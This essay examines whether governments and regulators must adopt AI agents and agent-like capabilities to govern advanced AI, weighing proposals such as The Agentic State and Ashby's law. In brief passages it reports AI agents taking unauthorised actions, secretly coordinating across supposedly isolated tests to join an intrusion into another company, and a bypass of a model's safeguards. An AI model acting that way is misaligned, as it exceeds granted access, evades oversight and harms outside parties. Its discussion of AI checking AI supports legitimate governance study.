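# Must Human Institutions Become More Like Agents to Govern Advanced AI?

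## The claim that institutions must become more like agents

Governments control risky technologies through slow institutions. A legislature debates a law, an agency turns it into detailed rules, inspectors look for breaches, and courts hear challenges to the agency's decisions. Some officials and researchers now argue that these institutions cannot govern advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models, and the agents that companies build on them) unless they become more like agents themselves. They would need agent-like capability, meaning the capacity to perceive, decide and act quickly towards set goals, with little fresh human authorisation at each step.

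Nikhil Rathi is chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. In a speech of 24 June 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, he said that "legislation will never keep up". The following month Sheldon Mills wrote in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a review for the FCA's board, that giving the regulator AI-enabled tools to detect system-wide risks "is a necessity". On AI policy more broadly, Caputo (2025) similarly writes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that regulation of advanced AI "will have to incorporate AI tools". *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further, stating that governments "will need AI systems" that carry values such as due process and check the AI systems of companies and of other branches of government.

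Several of these people make a weaker claim than the slogan. Rathi also said that some areas will still need detailed rules. Mills thinks full autonomy is unlikely to fit British regulation or public attitudes, and wants the new tools to support human supervisors. Caputo wants delegation to be narrow and subject to review, and suggests that people might keep the design of critical risk thresholds for themselves.

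### AI agents, regulators and accountability

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, while a plain chatbot only produces text for a person to use. If a delivery is late, a chatbot can draft a complaint. An agent with access to an email account and a web browser can also send the complaint, read the reply, fill in the refund form and try again if the form fails. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four properties that come in degrees: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Under this account, an agent does not need to have beliefs or desires like a person's. An agent can be strong on one property and weak on another, so a regulator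 who knows only that a system is an agent knows little about how closely to watch it.

A regulator's work has four stages: rule, monitoring, decision and appeal. In the American version that Caputo describes, Congress creates an expert agency and gives it a limited power, guided by an "intelligible principle". Before the agency makes a rule, it notifies the people the rule would affect and takes their comments. It then investigates possible breaches, decides cases and gives its reasons, and courts can review what it did. Judges often know too little about the subject to say whether a technical decision was correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones it thought of later.

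That last check is a form of accountability, which is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Democratic control is broader, covering the power of citizens and their representatives to set, inspect, correct and withdraw official authority. An agency might explain every decision fully to a court, and so be accountable, yet be under weak democratic control because no elected body could in practice take back its powers. Steps that exist to secure accountability or democratic control, such as the comment period and the appeal, cause much of the slowness in the four stages.

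### Three meanings of "agent-like"

Someone who wants a more agent-like regulator may want it to act faster, to delegate decisions or actions to AI agents, or to behave as a unified actor with stable goals. Delegation here means giving a person, body or machine authority to act on another's behalf within limits. An institution can do any one of these three things without the others, though people tend to conflate them. For example, a regulator could decide faster whether to suspend an AI model without delegating that decision to an AI agent.

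The United States government did roughly this in June 2026. On 12 June it directed the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did so within hours, according to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Amazon said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards, Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other public models had similar ones. The Commerce Department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both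 models on 30 June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

So once officials had decided, the suspension took effect quickly. A department sent a letter, and no AI agent appears in any of these accounts. It is harder to say whether the government acted as a single body. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government" (quoted by Gold). That wording at least hints at disagreement inside the government when the letter went out. A government can evidently act quickly without AI agents, and perhaps without first agreeing on one view.

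Suppose an agency hands the testing to AI agents, which probe the model for weaknesses, compare it with rival models and draft a suspension order by the afternoon. The draft then waits for a board that meets once a month, while another department runs its own agents under a different standard of acceptable risk. The first agency has delegated much of its work, but it is neither fast nor part of a unified government. Or suppose every office of an agency applies one published standard in the same way each year, so that any developer can predict the result, but its human examiners take eight months over each case. This agency is highly unified and has given no authority to a machine.

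Philosophers call an organisation a group agent if it forms and acts on judgements of its own that are coherent over time. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sets out the philosopher Christian List's account, in which an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Firms, courts and states can meet that test. If List is right, many public institutions are already agents, and the demand that they become "more like agents" can only be a demand for more coherence. Fourie also reports an objection from Velasquez, who held that actions always originate in an organisation's members and that people ascribe intentions to a corporation only in an "as-if" sense. This disagreement matters a great deal for blame but less for institutional design, since on either view one can ask whether an agency's decisions this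 year are consistent with its decisions last year.

Distinguishing the meanings prevents some mistaken inferences. For example, the June directive is some evidence that officials can suspend a model quickly, but no evidence that they should let software decide when to do it.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for agent-like institutions runs like this:

1. AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.
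2. Ordinary means cannot close the gap.
3. Agent-like capabilities can close it.
4. The costs of those capabilities are bearable.

Few people dispute that AI moves faster than legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. But a regulator only has to respond before serious harm occurs, or soon enough to limit it, and can do so without matching the pace of AI releases. Dated records showing that officials reliably respond in time would refute the claim that AI outpaces institutions in the sense that matters, and so would a long stall in AI progress. One of Rathi's own examples suggests that regulators can act before legislation catches up. "Buy now, pay later"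 lending took about six years to come within the FCA's remit, but he said the FCA did not wait six years to intervene.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that ordinary means, such as more staff, wider legal powers, liability for harm and compulsory testing before release, must fail. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) states this claim in its strongest form, that "rules written in advance cannot govern outcomes" when systems move faster than oversight. A single working example of adequate control by ordinary means would refute it. Amodei accepts that AI is advancing faster than policy but still proposes a fairly ordinary regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority. Qualified third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.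 The government could block or reverse a release.

Under this kind of testing, a developer may not release a model until a tester has passed it, so a slow regulator delays the product rather than leaving the public exposed. The rule doesn't restrict what the developer does with the model internally before release. Amodei, who proposed it, heads a company that the new regulator would oversee, and nobody has yet shown that the proposal works. He thinks tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps soon.

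The line between ordinary and agent-like means is also unclear. A pre-set stop is a rule, fixed in advance, that automatically halts an activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Because such a rule is written in advance but acts at machine speed, the sentence in *Delegation Without Living Governance* is too sweeping as it stands. A pre-set stop could count as agent-like because it acts quickly and without fresh authorisation, or as ordinary because it needs no AI agent and hands no judgement to a machine. Counting it as agent-like makes the necessity claim much easier to defend, but also makes it a much milder claim.

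If ordinary means fail, agent-like capabilities must still be shown to succeed where those means did not, and that depends on what the bottleneck is. Faster detection helps only if slow detection caused the delay. In the June case, 18 days passed between the directive and its withdrawal. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, the directive was withdrawn because White House officials became less worried about people getting around the models' safeguards. Better monitoring software would not obviously have shortened that process. Trials would count against the claim that agent-like capabilities help if AI agents missed problems that human supervisors catch, or if the agents caught problems early but nobody acted sooner.

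Caputo warns that officials may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or to tell whether the system serves their interests, and that delegation may undermine the legitimacy of the result. Weyl and colleagues warn of "capacity without constraint", in which AI lowers the cost of monitoring people and concentrates discretion, so bureaucracies drift towards central control unless rights of appeal and civil liberties advance too. Evidence that people could not contest automated decisions, or that officials stopped checking them, would count heavily against the claim that these drawbacks are bearable. But measurement alone could not settle the question, because how much loss of control is too much depends partly on what a society values and on how bad it expects ungoverned AI to be.

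The conclusion needs all four steps, so being fairly confident in each one does not justify being confident in the whole argument. A reader who gives the first step an 80% chance of being true, and each later step an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give the full argument about a 41% chance.

### "Must" and "would help"

The claim that institutions *must* become more agent-like means that advanced AI cannot be governed adequately any other way. This is stronger than the claim that becoming more agent-like *would help*, which requires only that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If ordinary means turn out to be enough, the "must" claim is false, but AI-assisted monitoring may still be worthwhile. If agent-like capabilities do not work, both claims are false.

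Many statements that sound like "must" are closer to "would help", or say only that something modest is necessary. Caputo's "AI tools" include chatbots for research and editing, which he thinks everyone in AI governance likely relies on already. Regulators could need such tools without needing to let AI agents decide anything. *The Agentic State*, a white paper by Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), describes a government in which AI systems perceive, reason and act with minimal human intervention, and says the changes "may well be inevitable" if government is to keep its role. But it concerns public administration in general and leaves the regulation of AI out of its scope, so someone could accept all of it and still think a conventional agency should license AI models. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Learning as infrastructure*, a later version holds that delay now has greater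 downsides than early, thoughtful experimentation, a comparison that supports "would help" rather than "must".

### Three things to govern

"Governing advanced AI" covers at least three tasks: controlling the companies that build it, the organisations that use it, and the AI agents already acting in the world.

The June directive concerned a developer, so officials knew which company to write to, and that company could switch its models off for everyone. Far more organisations use AI than develop it, and Rathi cited studies suggesting that more than 80% of financial firms are already adopting it. Many of them, however, already answer to a regulator. Mills found the overall framework for British financial firms sound, and no firm that responded to his review asked to change the regime that makes senior managers accountable.

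Existing rules fit AI agents in operation less well. The European Union's AI Act sorts high-risk systems largely by their intended use and identifies the riskiest general-purpose models mainly by their capabilities, using computing power as a proxy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this approach suits agents badly because their risks often emerge when someone deploys them in a new setting or gives them access to new tools. It also describes a "many-hands problem", in which several parties share responsibility for managing a risk. In a recent example given by Fourie, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI systems had taken unauthorised actions outside the companies' own systems, and nobody has ascribed those actions to either company or to the developers who set up the tests. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026), Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça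 see a deeper difficulty because such agents function as institutions and actors at the same time.

Evidence about one of these tasks may therefore not apply to another. A letter that stops a developer within hours is little use against an agent that an unknown person runs on a rented computer. Similarly, an AI tool's success at spotting suspicious trades by firms that must report their data is very little evidence that it could judge a new model before release.

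## What the proposals would change in governments and regulators

The main proposals for more agent-like institutions describe how a government could work, but none of their authors has tested a whole design in practice. The most detailed is *The Agentic State*. Its lead authors are Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia who now advises Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, and Manuel Kilian, who runs a government technology centre in Berlin. They published the first version in May 2025 and a revision, with more than 20 contributors, that October.

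### Agents across the whole of government

Ilves and colleagues think governments cope badly with shocks because they organised themselves for stability. They also point to the burden of following rules, which they put at up to 3.5% of GDP in the European Union, though that figure comes from a 2006 European Commission document. Under their plan, AI agents would take over most routine decisions, while officials would set the agents' targets, supervise them and handle exceptions.

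In the October version, Ilves and colleagues divide government into twelve "layers". Six are kinds of work: designing public services, running internal workflows, making rules, checking compliance, responding to crises, and buying goods and services. The other six support that work: governance of the agents, data and privacy, technical infrastructure, cybersecurity, public finance, and people and leadership. The May version had ten layers, none of them for governance of the agents. It covered controls on the agents mainly in a short list in the chapter on rule-making.

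Rule-making would change most. Legislatures now often leave a law unchanged for years after passing it. Ilves and colleagues want legislators to set broad goals and let agents adjust the specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". In one example, a city tells its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that harms health, at the lowest total cost. The agent could simulate different limits, negotiate with companies' agents in a real-time emissions market, and change the limits as results came in. Appeals, delays and even signs of emotion in people's online dealings with government could also prompt changes to the rules.

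Under such a system, the owner of a small workshop might face one emissions limit in March and another in April. The new limit may reflect better evidence, but she could not plan for it or comment on it before it took effect. Ilves and colleagues describe the Agentic State as "real-time, not predictable", and as customised rather than consistent. Their design serves speed and delegation much more than unity, because the rules may vary from person to person and month to month even if the goals stay stable.

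Regulators would check compliance continuously instead of through occasional inspections. Ilves and colleagues point out that a certificate may show only that a company followed the rules on one day two years ago. They propose that an agent read the company's live data and tell the regulator whether the company complies. The regulator would never receive the data itself, which would protect trade secrets. It could also relax rules that it had made strict to allow for patchy compliance. But the agent would answer only the questions that someone thought to ask, whereas an inspector walking round a factory may notice a hazard that no rule covers. This is a serious drawback for advanced AI, because a new model's most dangerous ability may be one that nobody has written a test for.

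In a crisis, agents would take the first steps before people had time to react. They would raise alert levels, send out repair teams, answer requests for help and issue the first public statements. Software already does something similar when it blocks floods of malicious internet traffic. People would be "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the agents and can intervene but do not approve each action. Some mistakes would be minor, such as sending a repair team to a working substation, which would waste an afternoon's wages. But an agent that answered an ambiguous signal with an automatic countermeasure against another state could start a new crisis, a danger that Ilves and colleagues list among their open questions.

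They suggest four safeguards. Agents would log the reasoning behind every decision, and people could contest or override high-risk decisions as they happened. The law would tie every agent to a responsible person or institution, and each service would continuously publish its error rates and fairness measures. In October Ilves and colleagues added cryptographic audit trails, which make it hard to alter a record unnoticed, and procedures for referring cases to a person.

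The log resembles the record that American judges use to assess whether an agency gave its true reasons. It would show what an AI model wrote on the way to a decision, but a court would need another way to tell whether the written steps produced that decision. The safeguards also leave final authority partly unsettled. Legislators set the goals and people can override high-risk decisions, but Ilves and colleagues do not define high risk. They also ask whether anyone who insists on a human decision should have to accept a longer wait or meet a cost threshold.

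### One licence application

Suppose a baker wants to open a shop and needs a business licence. Today she finds the right form, gathers certificates, submits them and waits for an official to read them. Under *The Agentic State*, combined with identity checks of the kind that Estonia is now developing, her application might go like this:

1. She tells her AI agent that she wants to open a bakery. The agent works out which permissions she needs and, with her consent, collects documents from public registers.
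2. The agent contacts the licensing office. The office's system checks whom the agent represents, and whether she has allowed it to submit an application or only to prepare one.
3. A government agent reads her documents, compares them with the business and property registers, and resolves small mismatches such as two spellings of an address.
4. It tests the application against the licensing rules, which officials have written as computer code.
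5. If the case is routine, the agent issues the licence at once. If the case is new or complex, the agent passes it to an official.
6. The system records each step and the authority for it. If the agent refuses the licence, it gives reasons in plain language, and the baker can appeal.
7. After she opens, a compliance agent reads data from the shop, such as fridge temperatures, and reports whether she still meets the conditions.

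A baker with a routine case is clearly better off getting a decision from an agent than waiting. Ilves and colleagues imagine a 75% cut in the time it takes to set up a business. According to a summary titled *Vision Paper*, the October version would link agents' actions to authorised officials, but an official whose agent issues 10,000 licences a year can have considered only a few of them. Ilves and colleagues note that interns and accountants already prepare work that an official signs. They ask when an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act, but leave the question open.

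Targets can also cause problems. Ilves and colleagues suggest telling an agent to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. If 15 of every 100 applications break the zoning rules, the agent must either miss the target or interpret the rules generously, and its designers expect it to adjust its approach to meet its metrics. A target for *deciding* cases within ten days, whether or not the permit is approved, would avoid this conflict. Ilves and colleagues also propose an accuracy of over 97% for routine benefit claims, which would allow almost 3,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000.

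*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that total demand for public services could rise substantially if agents make it easier to apply. The baker's agent, for example, could apply in six districts at once and see which answers first. If the government's agent sends one case in twenty to an official and applications triple, the official's workload also triples. The design might well shorten the wait for routine cases but lengthen it for those that need an official.

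### Governments that fall behind

Ilves and Kilian mostly want better public services. Samuel Hammond is more worried about what will happen to governments that fail to evolve alongside AI. In the third essay of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he predicts that they will break up or shrink to a few core functions, and that private bodies will take over the rest, including protection against the misuse of AI.

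Hammond starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding information, striking bargains, and monitoring and enforcing them. He argues that institutions take the form that these costs favour. For example, a city regulates taxis partly because passengers cannot tell whether a driver is safe or honest. Once passengers can rate drivers and a company can track every trip, a private platform can do much of the city's regulatory work. Hammond says that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to the platforms. He expects AI to cause similar shifts in many areas at once. AI-assisted lawsuits would overwhelm the courts, so private arbitrators would take over, and shoppers would trust AI underwriters more than food inspectors.

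Hammond's taxi example is weaker than he suggests. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission also licenses the drivers who work for the apps, and in 2018 the city capped the number of their cars. An existing regulator extended its reach to the new companies by ordinary means. Hammond calls his wider timeline, which runs to about 2045, "informed speculation."

Hammond proposes that political leaders change institutions quickly enough to keep liberal democracy in the "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy. Because he fears fragmentation, this also requires some unity. But he leaves the design to a fourth essay, so the third gives a reason to act but no mechanism for doing so, and does not say who would hold final authority.

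*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies and may become unable to respond to the dangers AI creates. It reports that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were furthest behind. However, those agencies more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed between 2023 and 2024.

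The gap in AI capability between the government and companies could widen even if the government stayed the same number of years behind. If some measure of capability rises by 10 points a year, a government two years behind is always 20 points behind. If capability instead doubles every year, the same delay leaves the government with a quarter of what companies have, and the absolute gap doubles every year.

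Forethought wants the government to adopt AI steadily because a government that waits may automate in a panic after a disaster, with little time for testing. It recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying purchasing and modernising data systems. Some of its examples concern AI directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could test new models rapidly, and the bureau that enforces export controls could monitor compliance automatically. Forethought also suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and keeping staff who can step in if an automated system fails. In case the government stays slow anyway, it recommends preparing private auditors, which the government might authorise to act on its behalf, and teams of experts who could join agencies in an emergency.

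These changes would mostly speed up governments and regulators, with some delegation, and would leave final authority where it is now. Forethought calls for "red lines" between safe and unsafe uses of AI in government but does not define them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* wanted a fuller discussion of the risks, such as the government's growing dependence on AI systems.

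Forethought's figures also measure the adoption of AI, not the ability to govern it. A regulator with few AI tools can still keep an untested model off the market if the law gives it that power. Pressure to adopt AI can also backfire. The Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending, presented AI as a way to save money and shrink the workforce. According to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, this made an already difficult environment for adoption worse. The World Economic Forum is a sympathetic source, since it helped to found the centre that Kilian runs, but its *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) warns that governments may invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that never expand.

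### AI systems that check other AI systems

A government that relies on AI must also monitor it. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, members of a research team at Google, ask who audits the auditors when AI systems help decide on hiring, prison sentences and benefits.

The proposal borrows from the separation of powers. It calls for delegating oversight to AI but rejects unity, since each branch of government would use its own AI to limit the others. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether a risk assessment from an executive agency's AI meets constitutional standards. Private systems would check the government's systems too. Without such tools, according to the proposal, the US Securities and Exchange Commission would be relying on business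 school graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms. Some financial regulators have begun to plan for supervision with AI agents.

Checks of this kind work only if the systems fail in different ways. If a court's AI and a labour department's AI each miss 10% of violations, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same violation only 1% of the time. If both run on the same model, they may miss nearly the same 10%. For this reason, Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agreement between agents may be weak evidence. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's assessment before it sees the others'. He developed these ideas mainly for AI agents that do scientific research, and treats them as hypotheses to test in experiments.

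Agents might also cooperate when they are supposed to check one another. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were meant to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. A court's AI and an agency's AI might be much less likely to collude, since they would have different operators and tasks, but the incident suggests that designers cannot assume agents will stay isolated as intended.

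Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas say that humans remain in the loop and that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They do not say which official decides when two AI systems disagree, or who decides what "equity" requires when a hiring algorithm treats two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another.

### The parts these designs need

The designs share many parts, which are often easier to judge than the visions built on them.

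A machine-readable rule is a law or regulation written as code that software can apply directly. In the October version of *The Agentic State*, Ilves and colleagues call for "compliance-as-code", with a record of each version and automated tests. Code suits a rule such as "no bar within 50 metres of a school" but works poorly for "take reasonable precautions", because whoever writes the code must decide in advance what the legislature left to judges. Ilves and colleagues admit that earlier attempts at "law as code" struggled to catch on, and ask why theirs should do better.

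Continuous reporting needs shared identifiers and data formats so that the regulator's software can match records about the same company. Many public bodies are far from having these. Ilves and colleagues cite a 2023 report that 45% of British public sector organisations had no formal data strategy. The report came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells data systems.

Estonia has gone furthest with agent identities. An AI agent there cannot legally identify itself, sign a document or take responsibility, so it has to use a person's entire digital identity, according to the Croatian technology magazine Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes" that carry limited powers. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explains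 that a person could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting up to a spending limit. Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) reported that on 12 November the cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a unique code for an agent.

According to Ilves (2026) in *Built for Delegation*, Estonia aims only to extend its existing system for delegating authority to cover AI agents that act for their users, and not, as some early headlines said, to give those agents legal rights. The user therefore keeps final authority, and the plan is meant to support delegation rather than speed or unity.

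A related project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, covers the public bodies that receive an agent's requests. It treats permission to retrieve information, permission to act, and a person's approval or signature as separate things. An agent that may read the baker's tax record would still need separate permission to file her tax return. The project also requires that people be able to withdraw an agent's permissions, and that each action be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. It has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028.

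Bug noted that when the plan appeared in June, Michal did not explain who would be liable if an agent with its own code made a mistake. Making actions traceable helps answer that question because investigators know whose agent acted, but it does not settle how to divide the blame among the user, the developer and the office that accepted the request. The codes also do little about agents whose operators never register them. A public service can refuse such an agent but cannot stop it from attacking a website abroad.

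Logs make actions traceable. Törnberg runs a small online journal for AI research agents, with its rules in a "machine-readable constitution" and its decisions in a public log. But a log is useful only if someone reads it, and many governments lack the staff to do so continuously. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants in AI-related roles. They found that public sector oversight relies on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, and that AI agents worsen the existing weaknesses of this arrangement. For example, an office might approve an agent once and never review it again, even after the agent gains access to more databases.

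Software can also block an agent's action before it takes effect. The Inter-American Development Bank describes a system called Governance-as-a-Service that runs outside the agent. It evaluates each action as it happens and stops or escalates the risky ones. The Bank reports that the system blocked high-risk actions in experiments. Financial exchanges have long used pre-set stops, which are a simpler form of this control.

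Escalation means passing a case to a person, and its value depends on where designers set the threshold. If an agency receives 100,000 applications a year and escalates 2% of them, its officials must decide 2,000 cases. At 10% they must decide 10,000, which may require more staff than the agency has. A low threshold for concern overloads officials, but with a high one they see few cases until something has gone badly wrong. Neither setting catches cases in which the agent is confident but wrong, because the agent does not escalate them. An agency therefore also needs people to check a random sample of the cases that the agent treated as easy.

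A standing power lets an official or an agent act in specified circumstances without asking a legislature each time. For example, a parliament could let a regulator suspend an AI model for 72 hours after certain test results, with the power expiring after two years unless parliament renews it. Revoking a power requires someone to notice a problem and act, whereas a power with an expiry date ends by default unless its defenders justify renewing it. But renewal can become a formality, particularly if an agency has by then dismissed the staff who could do the work without the agents. Neither the Estonian principles nor the four safeguards in *The Agentic State* include an expiry date.

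### Private regulators and human auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators to supervise AI companies. They think that legislatures and agencies know too little about the technology to write good detailed rules, and that companies which regulate themselves do not answer to the public. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license regulators that show they can achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better methods of supervision, and the government would supervise them.

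Under this design, the government delegates to organisations rather than machines. A private regulator might use AI agents heavily or not at all, and the government doesn't need to act quickly or as a unified body in individual cases. The government keeps final authority because it sets the required outcomes and can revoke licences. In that respect, the design is close to the opposite of Hammond's forecast, in which private regulators take over because the state can no longer do the job. Forethought's authorised private auditors fall somewhere between the two, as a backstop for a government that has failed to build its own capacity.

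The obvious danger is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. A government can punish leniency if it can measure the outcome, as it can with road deaths or fraud losses. This is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful regulators may both have perfect records for years. The government would then have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes some of the expertise it lacked at the start. Hadfield and Clark's design depends on solving this problem, and is least convincing for the rare, severe harms that worry people most about advanced AI.

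Almeida and colleagues object to a different feature of the agent-like designs, their reliance on automation, because each new layer of software leaves less room for human judgement. People usually propose to govern AI agents with more automated systems, such as identity, registration and licensing schemes, because they assume that only software can match the agents' speed. Estonia's codes are roughly this kind of scheme, although they keep a named person behind each agent.

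Almeida and colleagues accept that occasional manual checks cannot keep up and that oversight must become continuous and use technology. But they want people to define and record every AI agent's objectives, and they want audits to remain "a human-led process". They would also spread authority across many centres, with local trials that involve the public, rather than build one hierarchy. They cite Australia's GovAI platform, where public servants can try out AI tools in controlled settings. Their design would therefore allow some delegation and some speed without unifying control, and people would keep final authority at each centre.

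The proposals leave open how human auditors could keep up with systems that, by their proponents' own account, make decisions far faster than people can oversee. One possible answer is sampling. If auditors check 400 licence decisions at random and find that 3% are wrong, they can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between about 1% and 5%, whether the agent made ten thousand decisions or ten million. They can then correct the code and reopen the bad cases. But a sample of 400 will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in a million decisions, and an audit after the fact cannot reverse a cyberattack. Human-led audits could therefore work well for decisions like the baker's licence but fail where a single mistake by an AI agent could do serious harm.

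## Whether control theory requires a regulator to match what it regulates

Some of the case for agent-like institutions rests on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. Its theorems are narrower than the lesson people often draw from it, which is that a regulator must be at least as complex and as fast as whatever it regulates. If that lesson were a theorem, a slow agency with few powers could not govern advanced AI however many staff it hired, and the claim that institutions must become more like agents would be nearly proved.

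### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented the best known of these theorems as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, the disturbance, chooses a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities on each side its variety. He assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the regulator's response is the same.

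Suppose there are 64 possible disturbances and the regulator has 8 responses. It would like the same outcome every time. But that outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can be the result of at most 8 of the 64 disturbances. A second outcome can cover at most 8 more, and so on. However cleverly the regulator plays, at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes will occur. With 16 responses the minimum falls to 4, and it reaches 1 only with 64 responses. If variety is measured in logarithms, the law of requisite variety says:

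V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In base 2 the example gives 6 − 3 = 3, and 2³ = 8.

The law supports the case for giving regulators more powers to choose from. If an agency can only issue a warning or a fine, and AI agents cause 64 kinds of trouble that each need a different remedy, at least 32 different outcomes will occur, and many of them may be bad. Better monitoring would not change this. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who built on Ashby's work, recalls in *The Viable System Model* (1989) making a similar point to Ashby about psychiatrists, who had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments.

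The number of disturbances may also grow quickly as agents are added. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced capabilities can emerge when fairly simple AI agents interact with one another and their surroundings. If each agent can be in 8 relevant states, two agents have 64 joint states and three have 512. An agency that studied each agent separately could badly underestimate the disturbances it faced.

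A regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances only if just one outcome is acceptable. If any of 8 outcomes would do, 8 responses might be enough for 64 disturbances. The number of disturbances also depends on how one counts them. Ashby describes a heated water bath whose temperature may be disturbed by a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 400 such events, yet a machine with three rules can handle all of them. A regulator that oversees a million AI agents may similarly face the same few kinds of problem repeatedly.

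Ashby concludes that when disturbances repeat, whoever is responsible can either respond each time or build a machine to do it. This is a good argument for delegating routine cases to software, but a much weaker one for letting software judge a new AI model with an ability that nobody has seen before.

Ashby says his law "owes nothing to experiment" because it follows from counting the cells in a table. For the same reason, no one can use the law alone to determine how many disturbances AI creates or which outcomes a society could accept. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes attempts to apply the law to institutions and nations as arguably "more art than science".

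### Why delay weakens control

The law sets no minimum speed for a regulator. In his game, Ashby assumes that the regulator finishes its response before the outcome starts to take shape, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat strikes. A regulator that cannot act that early has to use feedback, correcting errors after they occur. The water bath's thermostat, for example, cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask and reacts only when the water cools. Ashby shows that feedback can never be perfect, because the regulator gets information about disturbances only from the errors it is meant to remove. Feedback works well when small errors give warning of large ones, but badly when the first error is catastrophic.

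Delay makes feedback worse. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI agents suddenly start sending a public website 10,000 more requests an hour than it can handle, and that each hour an official cuts the agents' allowance by the whole excess in the latest figures. If the figures are current, one cut removes the excess. If they are an hour old, the official sees no excess at first and does nothing. An hour later she makes the right cut, but the next figures still show the old excess, so she cuts again and leaves traffic 10,000 requests an hour below what the website can handle. She then raises the allowance too far for the same reason. This cycle never ends, and if the figures are two hours old, the swings keep growing.

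Either more recent figures or smaller corrections would solve the problem. If the official cut only a quarter of the reported excess each hour, the excess would fall below 2,000 after five hours, even with hour-old figures. A slow regulator can therefore be stable, provided that the website keeps working while the excess falls.

Beer thought that late information was a principal cause of Britain's "stop-go" economy, according to the blog They Laughed at Noah (2007). In his Massey Lectures, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013), he called the time a system takes to settle after a shock its relaxation time. If the intervals between shocks are shorter than the relaxation time, the system may never settle. An agency that responded to one new AI model at a time, and took seven months on each, would fall further behind if developers released one every two months.

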